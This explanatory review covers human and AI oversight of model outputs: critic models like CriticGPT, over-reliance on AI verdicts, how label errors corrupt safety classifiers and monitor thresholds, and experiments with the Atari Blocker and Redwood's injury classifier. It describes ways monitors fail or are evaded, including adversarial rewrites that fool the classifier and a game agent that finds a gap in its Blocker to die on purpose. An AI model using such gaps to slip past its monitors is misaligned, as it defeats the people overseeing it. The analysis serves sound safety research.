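OpenAI later tried the same approach on computer programs with CriticGPT, a model it trained to write critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also raised many more trivial complaints and reported more bugs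 that did not exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques produced more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer false claims than CriticGPT made by itself.

When McAleese and colleagues adjusted CriticGPT to write longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. They did not know which balance between the two would be best for training. In one example, CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a program's check on file locations was insecure, but it also presented opening a file in read-only mode as a possible vulnerability. A reviewer with little knowledge of security might take both warnings equally seriously.

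The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second annotator rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but the result still shows that a single annotator can miss many faults.

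### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

These critics only looked for faults. An assistant that also gives a verdict can lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested several kinds of assistance for people judging whether single sentences from its Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly.

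The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that matched the most common one. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on the uncertain sentences.

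| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below no assistance |

The full package helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People did not do significantly worse when they saw a wrong verdict by itself, but they did when it came with a confidence score. Repeated warnings that the assistant could be mistaken did not prevent this. Showing people one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did not significantly help or hurt.

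When evidence-assisted people handled the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of the gain from 89.3% may come from practice, because the assisted judgments came from a later round that was open to people who had already done the task. In a still later round, people without assistance improved enough to raise the combined system's accuracy to 90.3%. By then evidence no longer helped, and the package with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting assistance to its users' skill.

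Two follow-ups found over-reliance in a wider range of tasks. One of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested people on questions where an AI model was unsure, showing them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

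Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on eight datasets, several of them about lies, sabotage and unsafe actions by AI systems. One form of assistance offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The other split the question into smaller ones. The AI had already answered most of these on the one dataset for which the paper reports the share.

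| Accuracy of three people's combined answer | No assistance | Possible answers with reasons | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that the AI got wrong | About 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The changes in the first row are small, but the second row shows a large loss. People with assistance corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, which they offset by agreeing with it more often when it was right. On the agents' plans, the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%, while they recognized more of the safe ones. Assistance had shifted them toward answering "safe", and wrongly answering "safe" is the worse mistake when a miss could be catastrophic. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, but the pattern matches the other two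 studies.

Hiding which answer the AI favored was not enough to make people's choices reliable. On a dataset of AI systems' lies, when the AI's favorite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one. The wrong answer probably came with more convincing reasons. This resembles the confirmation bias in the experiment with GPT-4's answers, except that here people could see alternatives.

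The best-supported response to this problem is to show people evidence and let them reach the verdict themselves. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice. This reduced over-reliance in earlier research, but Shi and colleagues did not test it. Whichever design developers choose, they should measure accuracy separately on items the AI is known to get wrong, because average accuracy over all items can improve even while people catch fewer errors.

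### More accurate, or only easier to check

None of these studies had one group label outputs and another critique them, then counted each group's mistakes. So there is no direct evidence that people judge danger more accurately when they write a critique. The AIMS labels were slightly more useful for training than the original ones, but written intents were not the only difference between the students and the original labelers.

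Experiments on models give mixed evidence on whether labels or critiques are more reliable. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often recognize a poor summary without being able to state what was wrong with it, which favors the label. McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier to say only whether someone had tampered with a program. On the 10% of programs where the classifier was most confidently wrong, their critic models still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time, which favors the critique. The results may differ because a critic can point to a bug's location, whereas a summary can be vaguely misleading throughout.

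There is a strong case that critiques are easier to check than labels. A reviewer can check a claim about line 40 by looking at that line, but to check the label "unsafe" they have to judge the whole output again. This saves time, but the reviewer still needs enough knowledge to judge the claim. A layperson who reads in a critique that a reaction would work at the stated temperature can only decide whether to trust it.

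Critiques also help only if the critic has found the fault. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, with no way to run the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critics could not spot the bugs either, because they had only one attempt at critiquing programs that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce.

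### What the critic overlooked

Critiques and outside assessors' written reports list only the flaws that their writers noticed. A critique that names one flaw may also omit others. In the larger Reddit study, annotators named only the most important shortcoming of each summary, so their critiques gave no reason to fix a second one in the rewrite.

One remedy is to ask a fixed question about every item, as AIMS did. Its annotators stated an intent for both safe and harmful prompts, so a blank could not be mistaken for a finding that nothing was wrong. McAleese and colleagues asked reviewers whether a critique had missed any clear and severe problem, but reviewers can report only the omissions they notice.

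A developer can plant flaws to estimate how much critics overlook. The 27% and 45% detection rates for misleading summaries are such estimates. They apply to real flaws only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. In the programming study, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural bugs that people had already caught.

Combining several people's critiques also keeps flaws that only a minority of them notice, which a majority vote on labels would lose. If three people each independently find a planted flaw 27% of the time, at least one will name it 61% of the time. Flagging everything that any annotator labels unsafe has the same advantage, but with a critique the next reviewer also knows where to look. At the rate in the table, three people working alone would submit about 0.7 invalid critiques per summary for that reviewer to reject.

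### Measuring agreement between critiques

If one annotator writes that a reply "gives exact quantities" and another that it is "too detailed for an amateur", someone has to judge whether they agree. Automatic similarity scores, such as the 0.62 for the students' intents, avoid that judgment but are a poor substitute, because two sentences can score as similar even when they contradict each other about whether a recipe works.

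People can make the comparison instead, though they sometimes disagree. Ferrao and colleagues had two people decide whether model-written intents seriously misrepresented the students' versions. The two agreed on 80% of 100 cases (kappa 0.60). The language model that made this judgment during training agreed with the more expert of the two on 74% (kappa 0.48).

People agree more about critiques when the question is narrower. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug they already knew about. That question requires a known bug, so developers can ask it when they have planted one but not when they are reviewing new behavior. Known bugs also seem to matter for training. Critics trained only on unmodified programs performed much worse, and the researchers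 suspect that people disagreed too much about those critiques for their ratings to train a good reward model.

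## How label errors pass into safety classifiers

A safety classifier trained on a wrong label may learn the mistake, and a correct classifier tested on one will score lower than it should. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and on which ones. When the danger is rare, which labels are wrong makes a very large difference.

### When most "unsafe" labels are wrong

Let π be the prevalence of unsafe items, *m* the annotators' miss rate and *f* their false alarm rate. The share of all items that annotators label unsafe is

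π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

The first term covers the unsafe items annotators catch, and the second covers the safe items they wrongly flag. Suppose one item in 1,000 is unsafe, and annotators miss 30% of the unsafe items and flag 1% of the safe ones. In a million items, they will correctly flag 700 of the 1,000 unsafe items and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only about 6.5% of their 10,690 "unsafe" labels are right.

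A perfect classifier would score very badly on a test that used these labels. It would flag exactly the 1,000 unsafe items, so the 9,990 safe items mislabeled as unsafe would count as misses. With 10,690 items labeled unsafe in total, its apparent miss rate would be 93%. A classifier that had learned the annotators' mistakes would score better.

The annotators in this table have the same error rates in every row.

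| Share of items truly unsafe | "Unsafe" labels that are right | Apparent miss rate of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1% | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 93.5% |

A developer who checks annotators on a balanced set of examples will therefore greatly overestimate the quality of the labels those annotators produce in real use.

One remedy is to have a second annotator review everything labeled unsafe and keep the label only if both agree. If the second annotator has the same error rates and errs independently, 490 unsafe items and about 100 safe ones will keep the label, so 83% of the "unsafe" labels will be right. But 510 of the 1,000 unsafe items will now be labeled "safe", up from 300. An expert reviewer would mislabel fewer of them, and would have 10,690 items to check instead of a million. Even a perfect expert could not recover the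 300 unsafe items that the first annotator labeled "safe", because those would not be reviewed.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

More data can often outvote random errors. Suppose annotators are equally likely to miss any unsafe item and equally likely to flag any safe one. If items of a certain kind are truly unsafe with probability *q*, the chance that such an item carries the label "unsafe" is

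f + q(1 − m − f)

The chance of the label rises with *q* as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, so a classifier that learns these chances accurately will still rank the items correctly. With the error rates above, a clearly safe item has a 1% chance of the label and a clearly unsafe one has a 70% chance. The developer only has to lower the cutoff from 50% to 35.5%. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct the training when the two error rates are known, so that with enough data the classifier approaches the one that clean labels would have produced.

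The amount of data needed can be very large when the stakes are high. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an item is a 0.02% chance that it is unsafe. Items at that threshold would be labeled "unsafe" 1.014% of the time, compared with 1% for perfectly safe items. Telling those rates apart would take about two million labels on similar items.

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose annotators catch the 70% of unsafe replies that are obvious and miss the 30% that are subtle. A subtle weapon recipe then gets the same label as harmless chemistry, so no cutoff will separate the two. More labels will only increase the classifier's confidence that such recipes are safe. If the same annotators label the test set, the classifier will appear to do very well.

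Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, put this in a general form. If ρ(x) is the probability that item *x* has the wrong label, the average training loss on that item is

(1 − ρ(x)) × (loss against the true label) + ρ(x) × (loss against the wrong label)

For a yes-or-no label, once ρ(x), the probability that item x is mislabeled, exceeds 50%, the model reduces its loss by learning the wrong answer. A dataset with an overall error rate of 1% can still have ρ(x) near 100% for one kind of item. Epping and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, missed nearly as many abnormal cells as their training labels did.

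In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) deliberately reversed some preference labels. They chose which ones with a formula based on features of each pair of replies, such as length, so the errors fell systematically on particular kinds of pair. They then used direct preference optimization to train a small language model on pairs with a clear difference in quality, and tested it on pairs with correct labels. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the small model's replies after this training to its replies before.

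| Training labels reversed | Test pairs ranked wrongly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 21% |
| 40% | 41.4% | 27% |

With 30% of the labels reversed, the model got almost as many test pairs wrong as if it had learned every reversal as a rule. Its written replies deteriorated sooner, and reversing 10% of the labels was enough to make them worse, on balance, than before training. On a second dataset with less clear-cut pairs, the replies did not become worse than before training. Their win rate stayed between 56% and 67%, although the model's rankings got worse.

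A standard correction that assumes the same error rate for every pair hardly helped: 26% of the test pairs were still ranked incorrectly when 30% of the labels were reversed. Xu and colleagues estimated a separate error probability for each pair from the lengths of its replies, which reduced the incorrect rankings to about 1%. This worked because length was related to the errors. But whether annotators misjudge a toxin recipe may depend on whether the chemistry works, which can't be determined from a feature as simple as length.

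### What an average score leaves out

Random label errors can look almost harmless in tests of safety classifiers. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained a small classifier, LeanGuard, on about 127,000 examples after randomly flipping some of their labels. Its average F1 on public tests was 83.04 with no labels flipped, 82.16 with 10% flipped, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%. The score fell by about 0.81 points for each additional 10% flipped, though the classifier was trained only once at each level.

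One likely reason for this resilience is that neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorize exceptions, and LeanGuard went through its training data only once. Brief training does not protect against a systematic error, because the network learns such an error as a broad pattern.

F1 is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most here. Its formula is

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

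so a miss costs the same as a false alarm, and missing a weapon recipe costs the same as missing an insult. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful items, 10 of them working weapon recipes. A classifier that catches 830 of the harmful items, including all the recipes, and raises 170 false alarms has an F1 of 83.0. If it then misses all 10 recipes and nothing else changes, its F1 falls to 82.4. That is a smaller drop than LeanGuard's when 10% of its labels were flipped.

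LeanGuard's headline score is even less informative, because it averages F1 over three tasks, one of which is recognizing whether a chatbot refused. Even a large change in the labels may barely affect such averages. For example, relabeling the AIMS prompts raised a classifier's F1 by only about one point.

Without any flipped labels, Na also found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items when its cutoff allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones. If one item in 1,000 were harmful, only about 4% of the flags at that cutoff would be right. The paper does not report how flipped labels affect the 44.8% catch rate. That effect would be more informative about rare dangers than the change in F1.

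Na found little sign that reasoning before the verdict helps a classifier correct mistakes it learned from bad labels. The same small language model scored 81.35 when trained to write out its reasoning and 81.42 when trained to give only the verdict. In another reasoning classifier, regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, so the reasoning seems mostly to have justified a decision already made. However, these models had only one to three billion parameters, and Na did not train a reasoning classifier on flipped labels.

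### Labels that set the cutoff

Developers also use labels to decide how cautious a finished system should be. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers a science question only if its uncertainty is below a cutoff. They set the cutoff using questions with known answers, aiming to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given, at 95% confidence. They then flipped some of the labels that recorded whether the model was right, and set the cutoff again.

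| Marks flipped at random | Questions answered | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

The first row matches the paper's standard method with a single cutoff, not the more cautious method that the paper proposes.

Random flips made the system more cautious because most of the model's answers were right, so most flips turned a right answer into an apparent error. If the true error rate is *e* and a share η of the marks are flipped, the measured error rate is

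e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

With 10% of the labels flipped, even a perfect model would appear wrong 10% of the time. That leaves no margin below the error limit, so the system answers almost nothing. Salem and colleagues call this a highly desirable property, because bad labels make the system useless before they make it unsafe.

One-sided misses would have the opposite effect. Suppose a monitor passes the replies it considers safest and sends the rest to human reviewers, and the developer wants at most 1% of the passed replies to be unsafe. Let *e* be the true unsafe share among those replies. If annotators miss a share *m* of the unsafe ones and raise no false alarms, the measured share is e(1 − m). A developer who loosens the cutoff until the measured share reaches 1% will accept a true share of

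1% / (1 − m)

which is 1.4% if annotators miss 30% of the unsafe replies and 10% if they miss 90%. If they recognize none of them, the measured share is zero at every cutoff, and the monitor can pass everything.

The annotators' overall miss rate could understate this problem. A monitor trained on the same annotators' labels will tend to pass the unsafe replies they overlook, so annotators who miss 30% of all unsafe replies might miss nearly 100% of those the monitor passes. The promised 95% confidence accounts for chance in which items are sampled, but not for mistakes in their labels.

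False alarms would make the monitor more cautious, but they could also hide the misses. If 10 of 1,000 passed replies are unsafe, and annotators miss 5 of them and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones, the measured share of unsafe replies matches the true 1% only because the two kinds of error happen to be equal in number.

### Counting wrong labels with a model

Published estimates of the share of wrong preference labels vary widely. Pan and colleagues report 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's high-confidence predictions.

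Much of the gap may arise because HH-RLHF labels are harder to predict than PKU-SafeRLHF labels. An HH-RLHF label comes from comparing two replies, but Pan and colleagues model each reply separately. The losing reply alone doesn't show whether it was bad or just lost to a better one. Safety seldom helps identify the winner, since GPT-4o-mini rated both replies safe in about 85% of the pairs Kumar and colleagues screened. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues use a severity level, which describes the reply itself and should be much easier to predict.

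A low estimate doesn't show that the labels are right, either. A model that has learned a systematic error will predict the same wrong labels, so the program will not flag them. If annotators marked every subtle weapon recipe as safe except for a few that a chemist labeled correctly, the program might flag the chemist's labels as mistakes.

The same risk applies to the training method that Pan and colleagues propose, which leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. When they deliberately flipped 5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, the resulting model explained 79% of the variation in the correct labels, and it still explained 77% when they flipped 20%. But the method relies on most similar examples being labeled correctly, and they aren't when most annotators overlook a danger.

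An older study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), compared HH-RLHF labels with the scores of eight leading reward models and had people recheck labels that conflicted with the scores. About 26% of the labels matched the scores of three or fewer models. That share was 39% in the harmlessness part of the dataset and 21% in the helpfulness part.

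Three annotators then rechecked 160 pairs and explained their choices. They could also answer that both replies were good or that both were bad. Some original labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the label favored a reply that suggested board games again. Such mistakes explained 64% of the cases in which all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label.

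Plain mistakes explained only 2% of the cases in which the new annotators disagreed with one another. The disagreements came mostly from different thresholds, different ideas of what counts as helpful or harmless, and questions that depend on taste. The annotators called both replies bad in many of the harmlessness pairs. If both replies are dangerous, a model and a person can choose different ones without either having missed the danger.

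Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset automatically. A chatbot trained on the cleaned version did at least as well as one trained on the original in up to 77% of comparisons scored by GPT-4. The cleaning evidently changed the chatbot, but scores from another model are weak evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

### Errors in the test set

Public test sets contain wrong labels too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes Astroware AI's classifier for user prompts and an audit of 1,420 cases in which the classifier and a test set disagreed. The developers checked each case against their own written safety rules and concluded that the test set was wrong in 51.5% of the cases and the classifier in 45.6%. They left the other 2.9% undecided.

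Most of the label errors marked harmless prompts as harmful. The test label was wrong in 77% of the classifier's apparent misses but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. The prompts labeled harmful included requests for a joke about men, 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a plan for world domination. After the developers corrected such labels, the smaller model's measured miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its measured false alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%.

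We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic when annotators flag too many harmless items, because a good classifier's correct decisions on those items are counted as misses. Adjusting the classifier to improve its score would teach it to refuse harmless content such as jokes.

Harmful prompts mislabeled as safe are rare, but they may matter more than the reverse error. The percentages imply about 490 apparent false alarms, and roughly 15 of these were harmful prompts labeled safe in the test set, so correctly flagging them lowered the classifier's score. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, they included usable attack instructions presented as fiction.

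The developers audited the test labels with the same rules they had used to generate the classifier's training data, so the audit is not independent evidence that the labels were wrong. Some of their corrections are debatable. One prompt asks in Spanish how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook, and they ruled it safe because looking at public photos is legal. Someone worried about harassment might reasonably keep the original label.

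More importantly, the developers reviewed only disagreements. A dangerous prompt that both the classifier and the test set labeled safe could not appear among the 1,420 cases. If annotators and classifiers miss the same subtle dangers, the corrected miss rate of 3.1% is too low, and reviewing more disagreements would not reveal it. Experts would need to check a sample of the prompts on which the classifier and the test set agree.

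### Precision when danger is rare

A classifier can fail even when its training labels are right. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models produce replies with and without ten kinds of covert influence, such as emotional manipulation and hidden advertising. The researchers knew which replies should contain it because they had set the models up to include it, and people checked a sample. Simple classifiers trained on these replies learned the setting instead of the manipulation. They did badly when the same kind of influence appeared in a new context, with F1 falling below 0.15 for several kinds, and they flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

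Language models that acted as judges did better, at least when half of the replies were manipulative. The share of a judge's flags that are correct, called precision, depends on prevalence in the same way as the share of annotators' "unsafe" labels that are right:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

where recall is the share of manipulative replies that the judge catches. For one kind of influence, refusing or moralizing to steer users away from legitimate topics, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 82%. Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 22%. At a prevalence of 5%, its precision would be about 19%, and at 0.1% it would be below half a percent.

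GPT-4.1 had a description of the influence to look for. Judges that had to look for manipulation in general erred in different directions. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66%. The more recent GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10% against 19%) but missed more (27% against 20%). Developers have since released stronger models, but at any fixed error rates, a judge's precision still falls as its target becomes rarer.

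If a developer uses a judge's flags as training labels, the judge's false positives become label errors. If 5% of replies are manipulative, about four in five of the replies GPT-4.1 flags would be harmless. Human review of the flags would help, partly because manipulation is more common among flagged replies than among all replies. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of manipulative replies and wrongly flag 1% of the others. Their positive labels would be 79% correct if they read every reply and 94% correct if they read only the flagged ones. But if they read only the flagged ones, every manipulative reply the judge misses would enter the training data labeled as safe. GPT-4.1 with a description would miss 1% of manipulative replies, while o3 without one would miss more than half.

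## Two attempts to catch every failure

Two research projects, published in 2017 and 2022, tried to build classifiers that caught every failure, whereas most developers accept that a safety classifier will miss some. Each project trained its classifier on yes-or-no labels from people and treated one kind of outcome as a catastrophe, though nothing in either experiment was dangerous. The models are long out of date, but the researchers described their labels in enough detail to show where yes-or-no judgments worked and where they did not.

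### Blocking moves in Atari games

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent normally has to cause a disaster before it learns to avoid one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent every disaster during training. The person watched an agent play an Atari game, which was slowed down to give them time to react, and saw each move before it took effect. If a move was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

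Each decision served as a binary safety label. After about four hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. To avoid misses, the researchers could start with a very low threshold for blocking, which blocked many harmless moves, and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

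In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer only had to notice when one was about to happen and needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers served as overseers, so the people who labeled the moves had also helped define the catastrophes.

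Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Penalties without blocking were not enough. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again to relearn.

Road Runner was harder because agents learn to die on purpose. They can score more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike the others. The death rate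 rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

### Twenty minutes of corrections

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from one death in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without oversight, it was one in 200.

In this case, a large improvement followed a correction that took very little work, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrected labels. Saunders and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong or in which direction, and they did not retrain the Blocker on the uncorrected labels for comparison. Retraining alone can change which situations a neural network gets wrong. The agent also found the gap by chance, through random exploration, and another agent might never have found it.

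The corrections also depended on errors that people could recognize on a second look. Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so the researchers can't have studied every frame. They reviewed whole episodes and searched for frames where the Blocker's output differed from the label. They corrected the Space Invaders labels the same way, so one of the two perfect results also relied on corrected labels. This method works when anyone can see where the Coyote is. It would not help a layperson who has misjudged a toxin recipe, and the output of a classifier that had learned the same mistake would match the wrong label.

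### The price of rare catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here *C* is the total time, *t* is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. The first two rows of the table use their figures for Pong. The third is an invented case in which an annotator reads chatbot replies.

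| Case | Time per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 0.8 seconds | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that has learned to avoid the zone | 0.8 seconds | 100,000 | 120 | About 110 days |
| Chatbot, one dangerous reply in a million | 30 seconds | 1,000,000 | 120 | About 114 years |

These totals assume that someone works around the clock. At eight hours a day, the 110 days needed to teach a classifier one simple rule about a paddle become about 330 working days. Collecting examples of an agent's failures takes longer as its behavior improves.

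The most direct way to save time is to make catastrophes more common in the data. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes experiments with simulated agents in which the only danger was an obstacle. The researchers sometimes started the agent near the obstacle, and they withheld the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds, and the oversight took three to five hours. Developers can make catastrophes more common this way only if they know where the danger is. Starting an agent near an obstacle is much easier than putting one in a situation that will produce an unfamiliar kind of deception.

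Saunders and colleagues also suggest having people explain what made an action catastrophic, so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. They did not test this, but it looks attractive for rare dangers under their formula, because people would write explanations only for the catastrophes. If each explanation took a minute, 120 of them would add two hours to the 110 days. If the explanations halved the number of catastrophes the classifier needed, they would save about 55 days.

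### Stories without injuries

The second project applied the same idea to text. In 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, set out to build a classifier that would never pass a dangerous output, even if that meant rejecting many safe ones. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. A language model read three sentences of a story, mostly fan fiction, and wrote the next one. The classifier scored how likely that sentence was to describe an injury, and the system kept generating new sentences until one scored below the threshold. The researchers used injuries to stand in for the catastrophic behavior of a future AI system, partly because people without special expertise could recognize them.

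Under the annotators' written rule, a sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the earlier text suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. Another document covered unusual cases. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so annotators asked whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

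More than 100 people labeled the sentences, but 25 of them provided over 95% of the labels. Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and to make the classifier cautious, the researchers treated "Unsure" as injurious in training. Most training items (89%) had only one label.

Injuries were rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers increased their share of the first training set by searching for combinations of words that suggested injury, such as "sliced" with a weapon but no food. Injuries made up 10% of that set, compared with 2.4% of an unselected test set. By the formula from the Atari project, annotators needed to read only about a quarter as many sentences to find the same number of injuries. The researchers also repeated examples containing injuries up to five times in training.

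A search for violent words will miss injuries that the text only implies. To find those, the researchers used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a classifier and then training it on them. Contractors first wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages, and people labeled the paraphrases that the classifier had passed. In the last round, contractors rewrote passages that contained injuries, using a tool that suggested words to lower the score. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training examples.

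Deliberately searching for failures was far cheaper than sampling at random. In its original announcement of the results, Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one, for about $8. The tool accounts for only a small part of the difference, because contractors without it needed 20 minutes. After adversarial training, the times rose to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without.

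### A threshold below 1%

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that would not noticeably harm the stories. To find it, they had people choose the better of two sentences. They avoided numerical ratings because earlier work had found them hard to calibrate across raters. The project used comparisons to measure quality and binary labels to measure safety. The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury.

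If those scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.18% would be right when a miss is about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. But Redwood Research described an early version of the classifier as extremely uncalibrated, and the researchers chose the threshold by its effect on quality rather than by weighing misses against false alarms.

They tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 new sentences, of which 2,447 carried the label "injurious".

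| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First training set only | 2 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% |

All four versions missed only about 0.1% of the injuries. According to Redwood Research, filtering with the first version would reduce the share of sentences with an injury from about 2.5% to 0.003%. The filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers barely noticed, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Filtering this strictly would probably reduce quality more on a task with only a few good answers.

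### 391 disagreements

The table can't show whether adversarial training made the classifier better or worse on ordinary stories. A classifier that missed three injuries per test on average would miss two or fewer about 42% of the time. The labels were also too uncertain for a difference of one item to mean much.

Two annotators had labeled every test sentence, and a more trusted auditor had settled their disagreements. The annotators disagreed on 391 of the ordinary sentences, or 0.39%. Agreement was excellent even for the rare injuries, since the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.92 and positive agreement of 91% to 93%. But the classifiers differed by only one item, so a different verdict on just one of the 391 disputed sentences could have changed their ranking.

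Both annotators could also have overlooked the same injury and so agreed. Suppose they erred independently. If half of the disagreements arose because one annotator overlooked an injury, both would have overlooked about four more. If all the disagreements arose that way, both would have overlooked about 19. So even if the classifier had appeared to miss nothing, it could still have missed some injuries.

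The four classifiers' recorded misses covered four different sentences, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. In one of the others, a character tells the superhero Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met. Logan might have been hurt or ill, but he might also have been drunk. The first and last classifiers each missed two injuries, but the first missed the clear case and the last caught it. A single sentence is too little evidence that the last classifier was better.

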